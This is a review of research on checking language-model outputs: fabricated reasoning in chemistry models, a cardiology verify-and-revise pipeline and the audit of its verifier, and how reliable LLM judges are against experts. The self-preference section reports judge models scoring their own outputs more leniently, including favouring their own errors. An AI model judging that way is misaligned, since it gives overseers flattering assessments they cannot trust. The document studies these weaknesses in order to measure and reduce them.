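Correcting a fact doesn't necessarily correct the conclusion. Polat and colleagues gave models 52 tasks that depended on a checkable value, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. The models got 83% right without checking and 80% with the correction loop, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In an audit of the verifier's flags, 203 of 205 concerned details that had no effect on the answer. The loop also turned 8% of the correct answers into wrong ones, and it couldn't catch arithmetic mistakes that followed a correct formula. Adding a program that calculated the final quantity from the verified value raised accuracy to 90%. Qwen3-235B improved from 73% to 100%, while the other models changed little.

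An explanation can also contain fabrications when its answer is right. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) had models identify molecules from written descriptions. A program then checked the reasoning for functional groups, which are small clusters of atoms that give a molecule typical properties. The program counted a group as fabricated if the group was absent from the question, the model's answer and the reference molecule.

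Chem-R, a model trained for chemistry, identified 41% of 3,300 molecules exactly. In about 31% of those correct answers, the reasoning included at least one fabricated group. The correlation between fabrication and correctness was below 0.02, so checking the final molecule would reveal almost nothing about whether the reasoning contained fabrications.

These statements also had little influence on the answers. Li and colleagues took 669 correct responses, including some from other tasks, and replaced a functional group with a wrong one in either the question or the reasoning. The change made 41.3% of the answers wrong when it was in the question, but only 5.1% when it was in the reasoning. A false statement about the molecule may therefore mislead a reader without affecting the model's answer.

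The researchers continued training Chem-R, rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning contained no fabricated groups. This reduced the share of fabricated claims from 22.6% to 4.3% without hurting performance on the tasks.

*MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026) checks the steps of the reasoning as well as its facts. A model writes its reasoning as operations on a molecule, such as adding an atom or breaking a bond, and a program rejects any step that breaks the rules. When allowed up to eight rewrites, Qwen3.6-27B did better on all 12 kinds of task than it did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy in predicting the products of a reaction, for instance, rose from 35.0% to 62.8%.

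A valid series of steps can still lead to the wrong molecule. When Qwen built molecules from written descriptions, the program accepted 2,608 of its 3,300 attempts, but only 1,075 of those were correct. The model selects which requirements to turn into checks, and it can leave out or misread part of the description. Acceptance was a much better indicator of correctness when the task specified how many atoms the molecule should have, because the model could translate that requirement directly into a check. On those tasks, 444 of the 467 accepted attempts were correct.

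## Cardiology answers checked claim by claim, and the checker audited

A chemistry database has one formula for each compound, so a program can compare it directly with a model's answer. Medical guidelines are harder to check against because they consist of rules with conditions, such as which patients need a drug and how strongly doctors should recommend it. A checker has to read the relevant passage and decide whether the answer contradicts it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used a language model as the checker. They then manually reviewed all 606 claims it had flagged and found that fewer than half were real hallucinations.

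### Five stages

The questions cover four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC): heart valve disease (2025, 80 questions), atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm (2024, 50), diseases of the heart muscle (2023, 20) and prevention (2021, 10). Of the 160 questions, 100 describe a patient from a published case report and 60 ask about a specific rule. The system answers each question in five stages:

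1. **Answer.** GPT-5.4 writes six or seven sentences from memory. The prompt asks for specific thresholds and tells the model not to hedge.
2. **Split.** GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, splits the answer into claims and separates statements about the guidelines from statements about the patient. The system checks only the former.
3. **Retrieve.** For each claim, a search program finds the five most similar passages in the guidelines.
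4. **Verify.** GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable" and gives a one-sentence reason.
5. **Correct.** GPT-5.4 receives the refuted claims with the reasons and rewrites the answer. The system splits and checks the new version, and allows up to three rewrites.

This design is known as *verify-and-revise*. Masimov and colleagues withheld the guidelines from the first stage so that they could study errors that occurred naturally. They ran every question under four retrieval designs, three times each, which produced 1,920 final answers. The model fees for the whole study came to $51.82, not counting the hours people spent on the audit.

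The system corrects a claim only if a passage contradicts it, so it targets intrinsic hallucinations but not extrinsic ones. If GPT-5.4 fabricates something that the guidelines never mention, the correct label is "unverifiable", and the claim stays in the answer.

### One wrong threshold

Masimov and colleagues leave case studies of individual claims to future work, but they do list some errors. For example, two of GPT-5.4's answers gave 175 beats per minute as the threshold for atrial high-rate episodes, which are bursts of rapid activity in the heart's upper chambers recorded by pacemakers and similar implants. The ESC (2024) atrial fibrillation guideline sets the threshold at 170 beats per minute and says the episodes generally last more than five minutes.

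The number probably came from the previous guideline. *Atrial High‐Rate Episodes Mirror Atrial Fibrillation in Stroke Prediction* gives the ESC's 2020 criterion as a rate above 175 for more than five minutes.

After the split, the search should have found the new definition in a footnote to a table. The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, should then have labelled the claim "refuted", with a reason such as "the guideline sets the threshold at 170", and GPT-5.4 should have changed the number. Instead, GPT-4.1-mini accepted the claim both times, so it never reached the correction stage. Either the search missed the footnote or the verifier failed to detect a difference of five beats. No one noticed the mistake until a doctor reviewed a sample of accepted claims.

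### What the verifier flagged

The audit sorted the 606 flagged claims into four groups:

| Group | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| Verifier error | agrees with the guideline | 235 | 38.8% |
| Deviation from another source | correct according to an outside source, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
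| Version mismatch | follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

These figures count a claim again each time it recurred under another retrieval design or in another run. Merging the repeats leaves 160 distinct claims, of which 59 are true hallucinations. The number of questions is also 160, but this is a coincidence.

Verifier precision was thus 47%, but this depends on what counts as an error. A doctor who wants current advice would consider an outdated threshold wrong, and counting version mismatches as errors raises precision to 53%. The doctor who reviewed the accepted claims counted the threshold of 175 as an error, but the audit might have called it a version mismatch if the verifier had flagged it.

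The audit may also have understated the verifier's precision. An internist who co-wrote the paper confirmed the true hallucinations, but the paper describes no such review of the 235 claims labelled as verifier errors. A second model also rejected 113 of them. Even if all 113 were actually wrong, precision would be only about 66%.

Precision was low mainly because errors were rare. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims and flagged 606, or 4% of the total. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the correct claims.

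Other audits of language-model checkers found the same imbalance. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that an automatic fact-checker had compared with web pages. Where the two people agreed, 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a similar system for cancer guidelines with GPT-4o. On four sets of questions, its precision ranged from 66% to 100% and its recall from 46% to 78%. Increasing the number of worked examples in the prompts from zero to four lowered precision from 95% to 61% and raised recall from 44% to 78%. The team preferred four examples because the rewriting step could still dismiss a false alarm.

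### Near misses

Most of the 59 distinct hallucinations were small deviations from a real rule:

| Error type | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | 25 | 42% | 175 beats per minute instead of 170 |
| Strength or logic of a recommendation | 14 | 24% | "is recommended" instead of "should be considered" |
| Class or level of evidence | 8 | 14% | Class I instead of Class IIa |
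| Population | 6 | 10% | a rule for some patients extended to others |
| Fabricated attribution | 6 | 10% | a citation to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the statement |

The wording of a recommendation matters because each phrase has a fixed meaning. The ESC uses "is recommended" for Class I, where there is evidence or general agreement that a treatment is beneficial, and "should be considered" for Class IIa, where the evidence is conflicting but mostly favourable. For example, doctors use the CHA2DS2-VA score to estimate stroke risk when deciding whether to prescribe blood-thinning drugs. The guideline recommends using a score of 2 or more as a sign of elevated risk, but says only that a score of 1 "should be considered" a sign of it. An answer that uses "recommended" for both overstates the case for treating patients who score 1.

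Masimov and colleagues call this pattern drift rather than invention, since the model seems to recall an older value or a neighbouring rule. They suggest adding a checker that compares numbers and recommendation verbs with the retrieved passage, which looks promising. However, the table probably understates how often the model invents things, because an invention that contradicts no passage isn't flagged.

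### Four retrieval designs

The coarse design divided the guidelines into 525 passages and kept each table whole. The atomic design had 1,035 passages and split the recommendation tables, so that each recommendation stood alone with its class and level of evidence. The other two designs also used the atomic passages, but searched only the relevant guideline or only the relevant section of it.

| Design | Distinct hallucinations caught, out of 59 | True hallucinations among all flagged claims | Precision |
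|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 42 | 63 of 141 | 44.7% |
| Atomic | 42 | 72 of 154 | 46.8% |
| Atomic, right guideline only | 43 | 71 of 157 | 45.2% |
| Atomic, right section only | 47 | 78 of 154 | 50.6% |

Restricting the search to the right section worked best, presumably because it removed similar-looking rules for other patients. But the gap in precision between the best and worst designs is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also knew the right section because they had written each question from it, whereas a doctor treating a patient may not know which section to search.

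A claim that several designs flagged was more likely to be wrong. Of the distinct claims that all four flagged, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those that only one flagged. But acting only on claims that at least three designs flagged would give a precision of 50.7%, no better than the section filter alone.

### Why three runs found more errors

A single run caught an average of 36% to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations, depending on the design. Three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. Of the hallucinations that a design caught, more than half were caught in only one of its three runs, and about 12% were caught in all three.

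Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs wherever it is important to catch errors. But each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so an error the verifier caught in only one run may have been absent from the other two answers. Catching a wrong threshold in the second answer helps someone who reads the first only if both answers contain the same mistake.

The numbers fit this interpretation. If each run independently catches 41.2% of the errors, three runs together should catch 1 − (1 − 0.412)³, or 79.7%. The best design caught 47 of 59, which is also 79.7%. Repeated checks of one fixed answer would be unlikely to be this independent, because a verifier tends to make mistakes on the same claims each time.

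Studies that repeated only the verdict found much smaller benefits. Vladika and colleagues collected several verdicts on each claim and saw no significant improvement. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) explains that averaging reduces random variation but leaves consistent bias unchanged. In its tests, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with sixteen. Repeating the split into claims may add more variety, since Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

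### A second verifier

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims and 300 supported ones, using the same prompt and passages as the first verifier. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, usually described as moderate agreement. Flagged claims made up two-thirds of this sample but only 4% of the claims in the experiment. In a sample with the experiment's proportions, the models would agree on about 95% of claims, but kappa would be roughly 0.48, almost the same as before.

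Requiring both models to reject a claim would prevent many needless rewrites. GPT-5.4 rejected 383 of the 606 flagged claims, including 234 of the 284 true hallucinations. The combined rule would raise precision from 47% to 61% but would miss 50 errors that the first verifier caught.

Doctors could also use the second model to find suspicious claims that the first had accepted. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of the 300 supported claims. The internist judged 3 of those 11 wrong, compared with 2 of 89 drawn from the rest.

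However, GPT-5.4 isn't a fully independent judge because it also wrote the answers and, like Jin and colleagues' models, may be lenient towards its own errors. The two verifiers also used the same passages, so a failed search would affect both.

### How a false flag damages a correct claim

Suppose an answer correctly says that a CHA2DS2-VA score of 1 "should be considered" a sign of elevated risk. The search finds only the rule for scores of 2 or more, and the verifier refutes the claim because the passage says "is recommended". The rewriting prompt lists the claim with the verifier's reason and tells GPT-5.4 to fix only that problem. As the paper describes it, the prompt doesn't include the passage, so GPT-5.4 can't tell that the objection is based on a rule for different patients. If it changes the wording to "is recommended", the verifier may accept the claim even though it is now false.

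The audit tracked what happened to each distinct claim. The table compares the real hallucinations with the correct claims that the verifier flagged by mistake.

| Outcome | Real hallucinations | Mistaken flags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 |
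| Different outcomes in different runs or designs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The system corrected 38 hallucinations but damaged 19 claims, most of which had been right. Weakening a claim is less dangerous than damaging it, but it makes answers vaguer. The system also weakened 11 of the 18 distinct claims that agreed with an outside source.

The verifier still flagged 76 claims in the final answers, and 27 of those flags were mistaken. Of the 49 genuine errors, 26 were original hallucinations that the system hadn't fixed, 17 (35%) came from the correction step, 3 followed another version of the guideline and 3 were new. The correction step may have damaged more claims than this, because the count leaves out any that the verifier accepted after the rewrite. Elsewhere, the paper mentions 44 flagged instances that were harmed by correction, so there may be up to 27 more.

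In Vladika and colleagues' system, GPT-4o's corrections turned 17% of the wrongly flagged true statements into false ones in questions about real cancer patients, and none in the other three question sets. For Llama 3 70B, the figure was 50%. Each of these percentages is based on only a handful of statements. Overall, correction improved 8% to 50% of GPT-4o's answers, depending on the question set, and made 0% to 8% worse.

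### Keeping, deleting or rewriting

One safeguard is to let the correction step reject the verifier's objection. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that extracts cancer symptoms from clinical notes and rechecks doubtful labels for up to five rounds. Of 367 claims sent back, 226 kept their original label and 80 received a new one. Another 59 went back and forth until the limit, and the system passed those to a human reviewer instead of keeping the last label.

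*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares deleting a flagged claim, replacing it with a sentence from the source, and rewriting it. One example answer contains the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but only the possible prison term appears in the source. Deleting the claim also removes the supported half, while the other two methods keep it.

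Across 916 answers, deletion lowered the share that the main judge considered faulty by 39 percentage points, but kept only 64% of the text. Rewriting lowered it by 28 points and kept 80%. (Another judge saw reductions of only 4 and 1.5 points, though it ranked the methods in the same order.)

False flags were a problem here too. The verifier's precision was 40%, and the system edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked as free of hallucinations. An extra check rejected any rewrite containing a number, date or name not found in the source. The same check would prevent some damage in the cardiology system, but it would not catch a change from "should be considered" to "is recommended".

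Another precaution is to keep a rewrite only if its measured accuracy improves, as in *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026). But if the same verifier measures the accuracy, it may score the damaged version higher. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends counting corrections and newly introduced errors separately, and measuring how much supported content survives.

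### How many final answers contain an error?

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers (32 of 1,920) contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors the verifier still flagged at the end, so the measured rate would be zero if the verifier accepted everything.

To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts, and found 5 wrong. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that the second model had disputed, so the estimate has to weight the two groups by their shares of the 300 supported claims:

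$$\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89}+\frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11}\approx 0.032$$

A miss rate of 3.2% implies about 452 wrong claims among the 14,274 accepted ones. The estimate is based on only five errors, two of which were the same wrong threshold, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 95 to 963 wrong claims.

The final answers would then be much less reliable than one would expect from the 1.7%. With about 7.4 accepted claims per answer, 21% of answers would contain at least one error if the errors are independent, with a range of 5% to 40%. This assumes that most accepted claims from the first draft survive into the final answer, which is likely because the rewriting prompt tells the model to leave them alone. Not all of these errors would harm a patient. One of the five was a blood-pressure target that wrongly excluded a reading of exactly 130. But the review covered only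 claims labelled "supported", so the estimate leaves out any errors in the "unverifiable" ones.

The system reduced hallucinated claims roughly sixfold, from 284 to 49. The paper concludes that the reduction was roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 to 32, but it compares 284 claims with 32 answers, and an answer with several wrong claims counts only once.

Even that leaves out the errors the verifier missed, estimated at 452. Adding these to both figures, wrong claims fall from 736 to 501, by about a third. The confidence interval for missed errors puts the reduction between 19% and 62%. On this estimate, the verifier caught only 39% of the wrong claims, so by the error-reduction identity, even perfect rewriting could not have removed more than 39%.

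### Giving the writer the guideline first

Masimov and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative of putting the relevant passages in the first prompt. This would probably prevent many of the outdated thresholds, but not every error. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which the latest models of four big developers, OpenAI and Google among them, had the source document and still showed hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

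Vladika and colleagues did supply guideline passages from the start, so their results show what checking adds. On 60 fairly direct test questions, 88% of the answers had no flagged facts, and correction improved 10% of the answers. On 40 questions about real patients whose cases a hospital's cancer specialists had discussed, correction improved 50% of the answers and made 7.5% worse. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as writing the first answer.

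Self-Refine, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, sometimes did better than claim-by-claim checking. On a benchmark that scores medical answers against 1,337 criteria, Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points and checking raised it by 1.1. The two methods were about equal for recent Gemini models, and checking was better for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model (4.4 points against 0.8). Self-Refine may have helped GPT-4o more because it can add missing content, whereas checking only corrects what is already in the answer.

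## Language-model judges and small expert samples

A doctor read 100 of the claims that the cardiology team's verifier had accepted, and without this check the team could not have estimated how many errors the verifier had missed. Few developers can get much more expert time than that, so many let a language model judge the rest. Whether such a judge can replace an expert depends on the model and the kind of error. Developers need only a fairly small set of expert labels to measure this, and they can often use the same labels to correct the judge's figures.

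### A test made up of failures

In *CLEXEVAL*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges approve medical answers that experts have marked as failures. They took 40 descriptions of rare cases and prepared five versions of each, from the full text to one without the main clues. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, diagnosed every version and explained their reasoning. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the outputs from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, such as diagnosis, comparison with alternative diagnoses, use of evidence and clarity.

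The team collected the 142 outputs that had scored 0.25 or lower on any of these qualities. Four judges then scored these outputs with the same rules. Each judge's prompt included the full case and the correct diagnosis, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

| Judge | Failures approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
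| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |

Two of the judges gave a few responses without a valid score. All the judges are small or older models. Three have 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is a budget model from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to what a leading model would do in December 2026.

The approval rate is one minus detection recall, so GPT-4o-mini caught 52% of the failures and HuatuoGPT caught none. Because the set contains no good outputs, it can't show how often a judge wrongly rejects one.

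Some of the 142 outputs failed on something other than the diagnosis, although the paper's abstract calls them all "clinically incorrect". GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses and 97.0% of the failed comparisons with alternative diagnoses, probably because the prompt supplied the correct diagnosis but no reference answer for the comparison. DeepSeek approved fewer of the failed comparisons (33.3%), but it approved every output that experts had failed for unclear communication.

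Giving a judge model the correct diagnosis didn't always help. Llama still approved 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses. In one case, the patient had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but HuatuoGPT's final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further down. The experts scored that answer 0, while the automated judges scored it 1.

HuatuoGPT's reasoning in that case mentioned signs of pyloric atresia, which may have misled the judges. When GPT-4o-mini's final diagnosis was wrong, its reasoning still mentioned the right one 68.6% of the time. A judge that searches the whole output for the supplied diagnosis can find it in the reasoning and overlook the final answer. A developer could avoid this by showing the judge only the final answer when it scores the diagnosis.

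Good writing may also have hidden the errors. On the versions with the fewest clues, experts gave GPT-4o-mini an average score of 0.88 for clarity, although only 32.5% of its diagnoses were right.

### Agreement with a clinician

A stronger judge gave scores much closer to an expert's in Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*. The team put 150 questions to four versions of a system that advises patients after surgery, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The baseline received only the question. A second version retrieved passages from patient leaflets, a third was fine-tuned (trained further) on sample questions and answers, and a hybrid used both methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer for hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and so did a clinician who didn't know which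 version had written it.

| Version | Correlation between judge and clinician | Judge's average | Clinician's average | Spread of judge's scores (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.64 |
| Hybrid | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| Retrieval | 0.80 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.73 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.70 |

Prabha and colleagues suggest that automatic scoring may be less reliable for more complex or nuanced answers. But part of the drop could be statistical, because a correlation falls when errors become rare, even if the judge is as good as before. If a judge and an expert each mark 60 of 150 answers as wrong and disagree about six, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.92. If they each mark only 10 as wrong and still disagree about six, the correlation is 0.68.

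This can't be the whole explanation, since the hybrid's scores had the narrowest spread but a higher correlation than the fine-tuned version's. The fine-tuned answers may have been harder to assess. Three clinicians who judged whether answers were correct also agreed least on this version, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.62 for the baseline. But on how closely answers matched the reference answers, which was scored separately, the judge agreed well with the clinician for the fine-tuned version (0.88) and least for the hybrid (0.73).

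The language-model judge's average scores were never more than 0.1 from the clinician's, and both found far more hallucination in the baseline than in the other versions. They disagreed about whether retrieval or fine-tuning produced less hallucination, but the difference was not significant in either one's scores. The judge could therefore detect a large improvement but not choose between two good systems.

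### Self-preference and shared errors

A judge may favour text that it wrote itself, which researchers call *self-preference*. Ajmal M. and colleagues compared the average score each model gave its own outputs with the average those outputs received from the other judges. HuatuoGPT gave itself 0.882 and received 0.786, while GPT-4o-mini gave itself 0.907 and received 0.856.

These gaps don't prove self-preference, because a lenient judge gives every model's outputs high scores. HuatuoGPT approved every failure it scored, so leniency could account for its entire gap of 0.096. Scores for a third model's outputs would help to separate leniency from self-preference. If HuatuoGPT also scored those outputs 0.08 higher than the other judges did, self-preference could explain only about 0.02 of the gap. But Jin and colleagues' models favoured their own errors even after an adjustment for leniency.

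Choosing a judge from another model family reduces self-preference but doesn't rule out shared errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so both may have learned the same outdated dose. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% do. Two judges that agree may both be wrong, although their disagreements help identify suspicious claims, as in the cardiology audit. An expert who looks up the current guideline can catch a shared error that comparing models would not reveal.

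### Correcting the judge's error rate

A small expert sample can show whether a judge's flags are roughly right. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to score the severity of hallucinations in answers from 0 to 100. An expert rescored 50 of the answers and came within 10 points of the judge on 45. The judge had given 41 of the 50 a score of at least 80, and the expert agreed with 35 of these ratings, or 85%. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 93%.

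The sample is much less informative about hallucinations the judge missed, since only nine of the answers had scored below 80. There were so few because Lee and colleagues were searching for prompts that cause hallucinations and kept the highest-scoring answer for each prompt.

To estimate the true error rate, a developer needs to know about both kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is another name for detection recall, the share of wrong explanations that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of right explanations that it accepts. If the true error rate is $p$, the share of explanations flagged, $q$, consists of real errors and false alarms:

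$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge flags 10% of explanations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated error rate is 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. In 1,000 explanations, about 67 would be wrong. The judge would flag 53 of those and 47 of the 933 correct ones, for a total of 100.

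When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on specificity. With the same 10% flagged, a specificity of 0.92 gives an estimate of 2.8%, and a specificity of 0.98 gives 10.3%. Experts would have to label about 200 correct explanations to narrow specificity to roughly that range. Sensitivity matters less, since changing it from 0.80 to 0.70 or 0.90 moves the estimate only to 7.7% or 5.9%.

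Sensitivity is harder to measure, though, because experts have to find enough wrong explanations. At this error rate, a random sample of 200 would contain about 13 wrong ones. Planting errors is quicker but tends to overstate the judge's sensitivity, as it did with the classifier explanations. If a judge catches every planted error and the developer enters a sensitivity of 1, the estimated error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.3%.

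The correction doesn't work for a judge that can't tell good outputs from failures. If HuatuoGPT approves good outputs as readily as it approved the failures, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula divides by zero. GPT-4o-mini had a sensitivity of 0.52 on the 142 failures, but failures alone can't be used to estimate specificity, so they aren't enough for a correction either.

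The formula also assumes that the judge performs as well on the new explanations as on the ones experts labelled. A developer who switches to a better writing model should measure both rates again, because its mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method statisticians introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The judge scores every explanation, and experts label a random sample. The developer finds the difference between the judge's average and the experts' average in that sample, then corrects the judge's average for the whole collection by the same amount.

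For example, a judge flags 10% of 10,000 explanations. In a random sample of 300, it flags 30, while the experts find 20 wrong. The judge's rate in the sample is 3.3 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for the whole collection is 6.7%. The correction works even if the judge is biased, as long as the sample is random and the experts are right. It corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which of the other 9,700 explanations are wrong.

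The experts could estimate the rate from their 300 labels alone, so the judge is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. In the method's simplest form, precision depends mainly on how often the judge and the experts disagree. The judge in the example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, disagrees with the experts on 6% of explanations. That is almost as many as the 6.7% that are wrong, so the judge barely helps. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would disagree on only 1.6%, and the experts could get the same precision with about a quarter of the labels. Later versions of the method give a weak judge less weight, so it can still help a little.

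### When the sample contains no errors

If experts find no errors in a random sample of $n$ explanations, the error rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. If a share $p$ of all explanations is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is $(1-p)^n$. That chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is an approximate upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence.

| Explanations checked, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as |
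|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 250 raises the limit to 1.9%, and two raise it to 2.5%. The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit for a sample of 250 in which they find no errors is 1.5%.

### Peak-Detector: rules for the numbers, people for the rest

Experts can concentrate on meaning if a program has already checked the numbers. *Peak-Detector* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined program and expert checks on explanations of heartbeat signals. Its system finds the peak that marks each heartbeat in recordings such as electrocardiograms, and explains why it chose those peaks and rejected others. A larger "teacher" model wrote sample explanations to train the system. The teacher's prompt contained candidate peaks and the correct answers, so it only had to justify those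 answers.

Before using an explanation for training, a program checked four things:

1. The peaks match the correct answers.
2. Every time mentioned is in the list of candidates.
3. The stated heights of the peaks and the intervals between them match the data, within a small tolerance.
4. The text follows the required template.

The program rejected none of the explanations. Reviewers then read a random sample of 250 per dataset, with the waveform on screen and the peaks marked. They rated 91.7% accurate and clear, 8.3% correct but vague, and none incorrect.

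Even if all 250 sampled explanations are clean, the error rate in any one dataset could still be as high as 1.2%. The largest dataset has 34,650 segments of signal, so it could contain around 400 faulty explanations. (The smallest has only 238 segments, so its sample must have been slightly smaller.) Pooling all seven samples lowers the limit to about 0.2%, but that limit applies to the average across datasets, not to the worst one.

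One of the teacher's explanations printed in the paper contains mistakes that the four rules don't cover. It calls a peak with a height of 3.031 the "second highest amplitude overall", although it also lists peaks of 3.200 and 3.164. The program accepts the height, which is correct, but the rank is wrong. The explanation also calls a heart rate of 64 beats per minute "bradycardic", or too slow, although doctors usually use that term for rates below 60. It calls the rhythm irregular too, although the intervals between beats vary only from 0.91 to 1.01 seconds, as they might in a healthy person. The recording came from a dataset of heart rhythm disorders, and the teacher may have relied on that label instead of the numbers.

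The trained system makes similar mistakes. Its explanation of the same recording gives the heights of the true peaks as 2.915 to 3.200, even though it has just listed one of 2.302. One example can't establish how common such errors are, but it suggests adding rules for ranks and ranges, which a program could check as easily as heights.

A rejection rate of zero could mean either that the writer made no mistakes or that the check is broken. Planting a few wrong times and heights would show which. The first rule works only during training, because nobody knows the correct peaks in a new patient's recording, but the other three can still be used there.

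### Which cases to send to an expert

So far the experts have read random samples, which is the right way to estimate an error rate. Sending them the cases where the judge is unsure is a more efficient way to stop errors from reaching readers. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out when a cheap check is enough. The cheap check scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the system uses the score to accept the answer, reject it or ask for an expensive check, such as an expert's opinion.

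They proved that the best policy has two thresholds if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, and so on. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the expert. Suppose an expert check costs £1, accepting a wrong explanation costs £20 and rejecting a right one costs £5. The expected costs are then:

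| Score | Accept | Reject | Ask the expert | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | £0.40 | £4.90 | £1 | accept |
| 0.90 | £2.00 | £4.50 | £1 | ask the expert |
| 0.10 | £18.00 | £0.50 | £1 | reject |

At these costs, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.20. An explanation that is 90% likely to be right still goes to the expert, because the expected cost of accepting it unchecked is higher than the cost of the check.

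Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. If 80% of explanations are right, a judge that gives every one a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but every case still goes to the expert. A useful judge is also *sharp*, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. Sharp scores without calibration are more dangerous. HuatuoGPT often gave the maximum score, even to failures, so a system that relied on its scores would accept those failures without expert review.

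Real judges are rarely well calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that doesn't need calibrated scores and instead adjusts the thresholds as expert verdicts come in. The developer sets a limit on the share of wrong answers that the system may accept, say 5%. The upper threshold then moves up whenever the expert finds a wrong answer that scored above it, and moves down by a step one-nineteenth as large whenever the expert finds a wrong answer that scored below it. These movements balance when 5% of the wrong answers score above the threshold. A second rule limits the share of right answers that the system rejects in the same way.

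The expert must also check a few randomly chosen answers that the system would have accepted or rejected on its own, because its mistakes on those would otherwise go undetected. If the system sends one in ten of them to the expert, each checked answer counts ten times as much in the adjustment. With these random checks, the algorithm keeps both error rates near their limits for any sequence of questions and any judge, apart from a margin that matters most early on, although the expert has to check more answers if the judge is bad.

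In tests on mathematics and puzzles, the method was about as reliable as checking everything, with far fewer expensive checks. Explanations may be harder because an expert's judgment of a paragraph is less clear-cut than a judgment of a sum. The 5% limit applies to the share of wrong answers that the system accepts. If 20% of explanations are wrong and the system accepts 5% of those, 1% of all explanations are wrong and accepted.

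### Learning checks from expert labels

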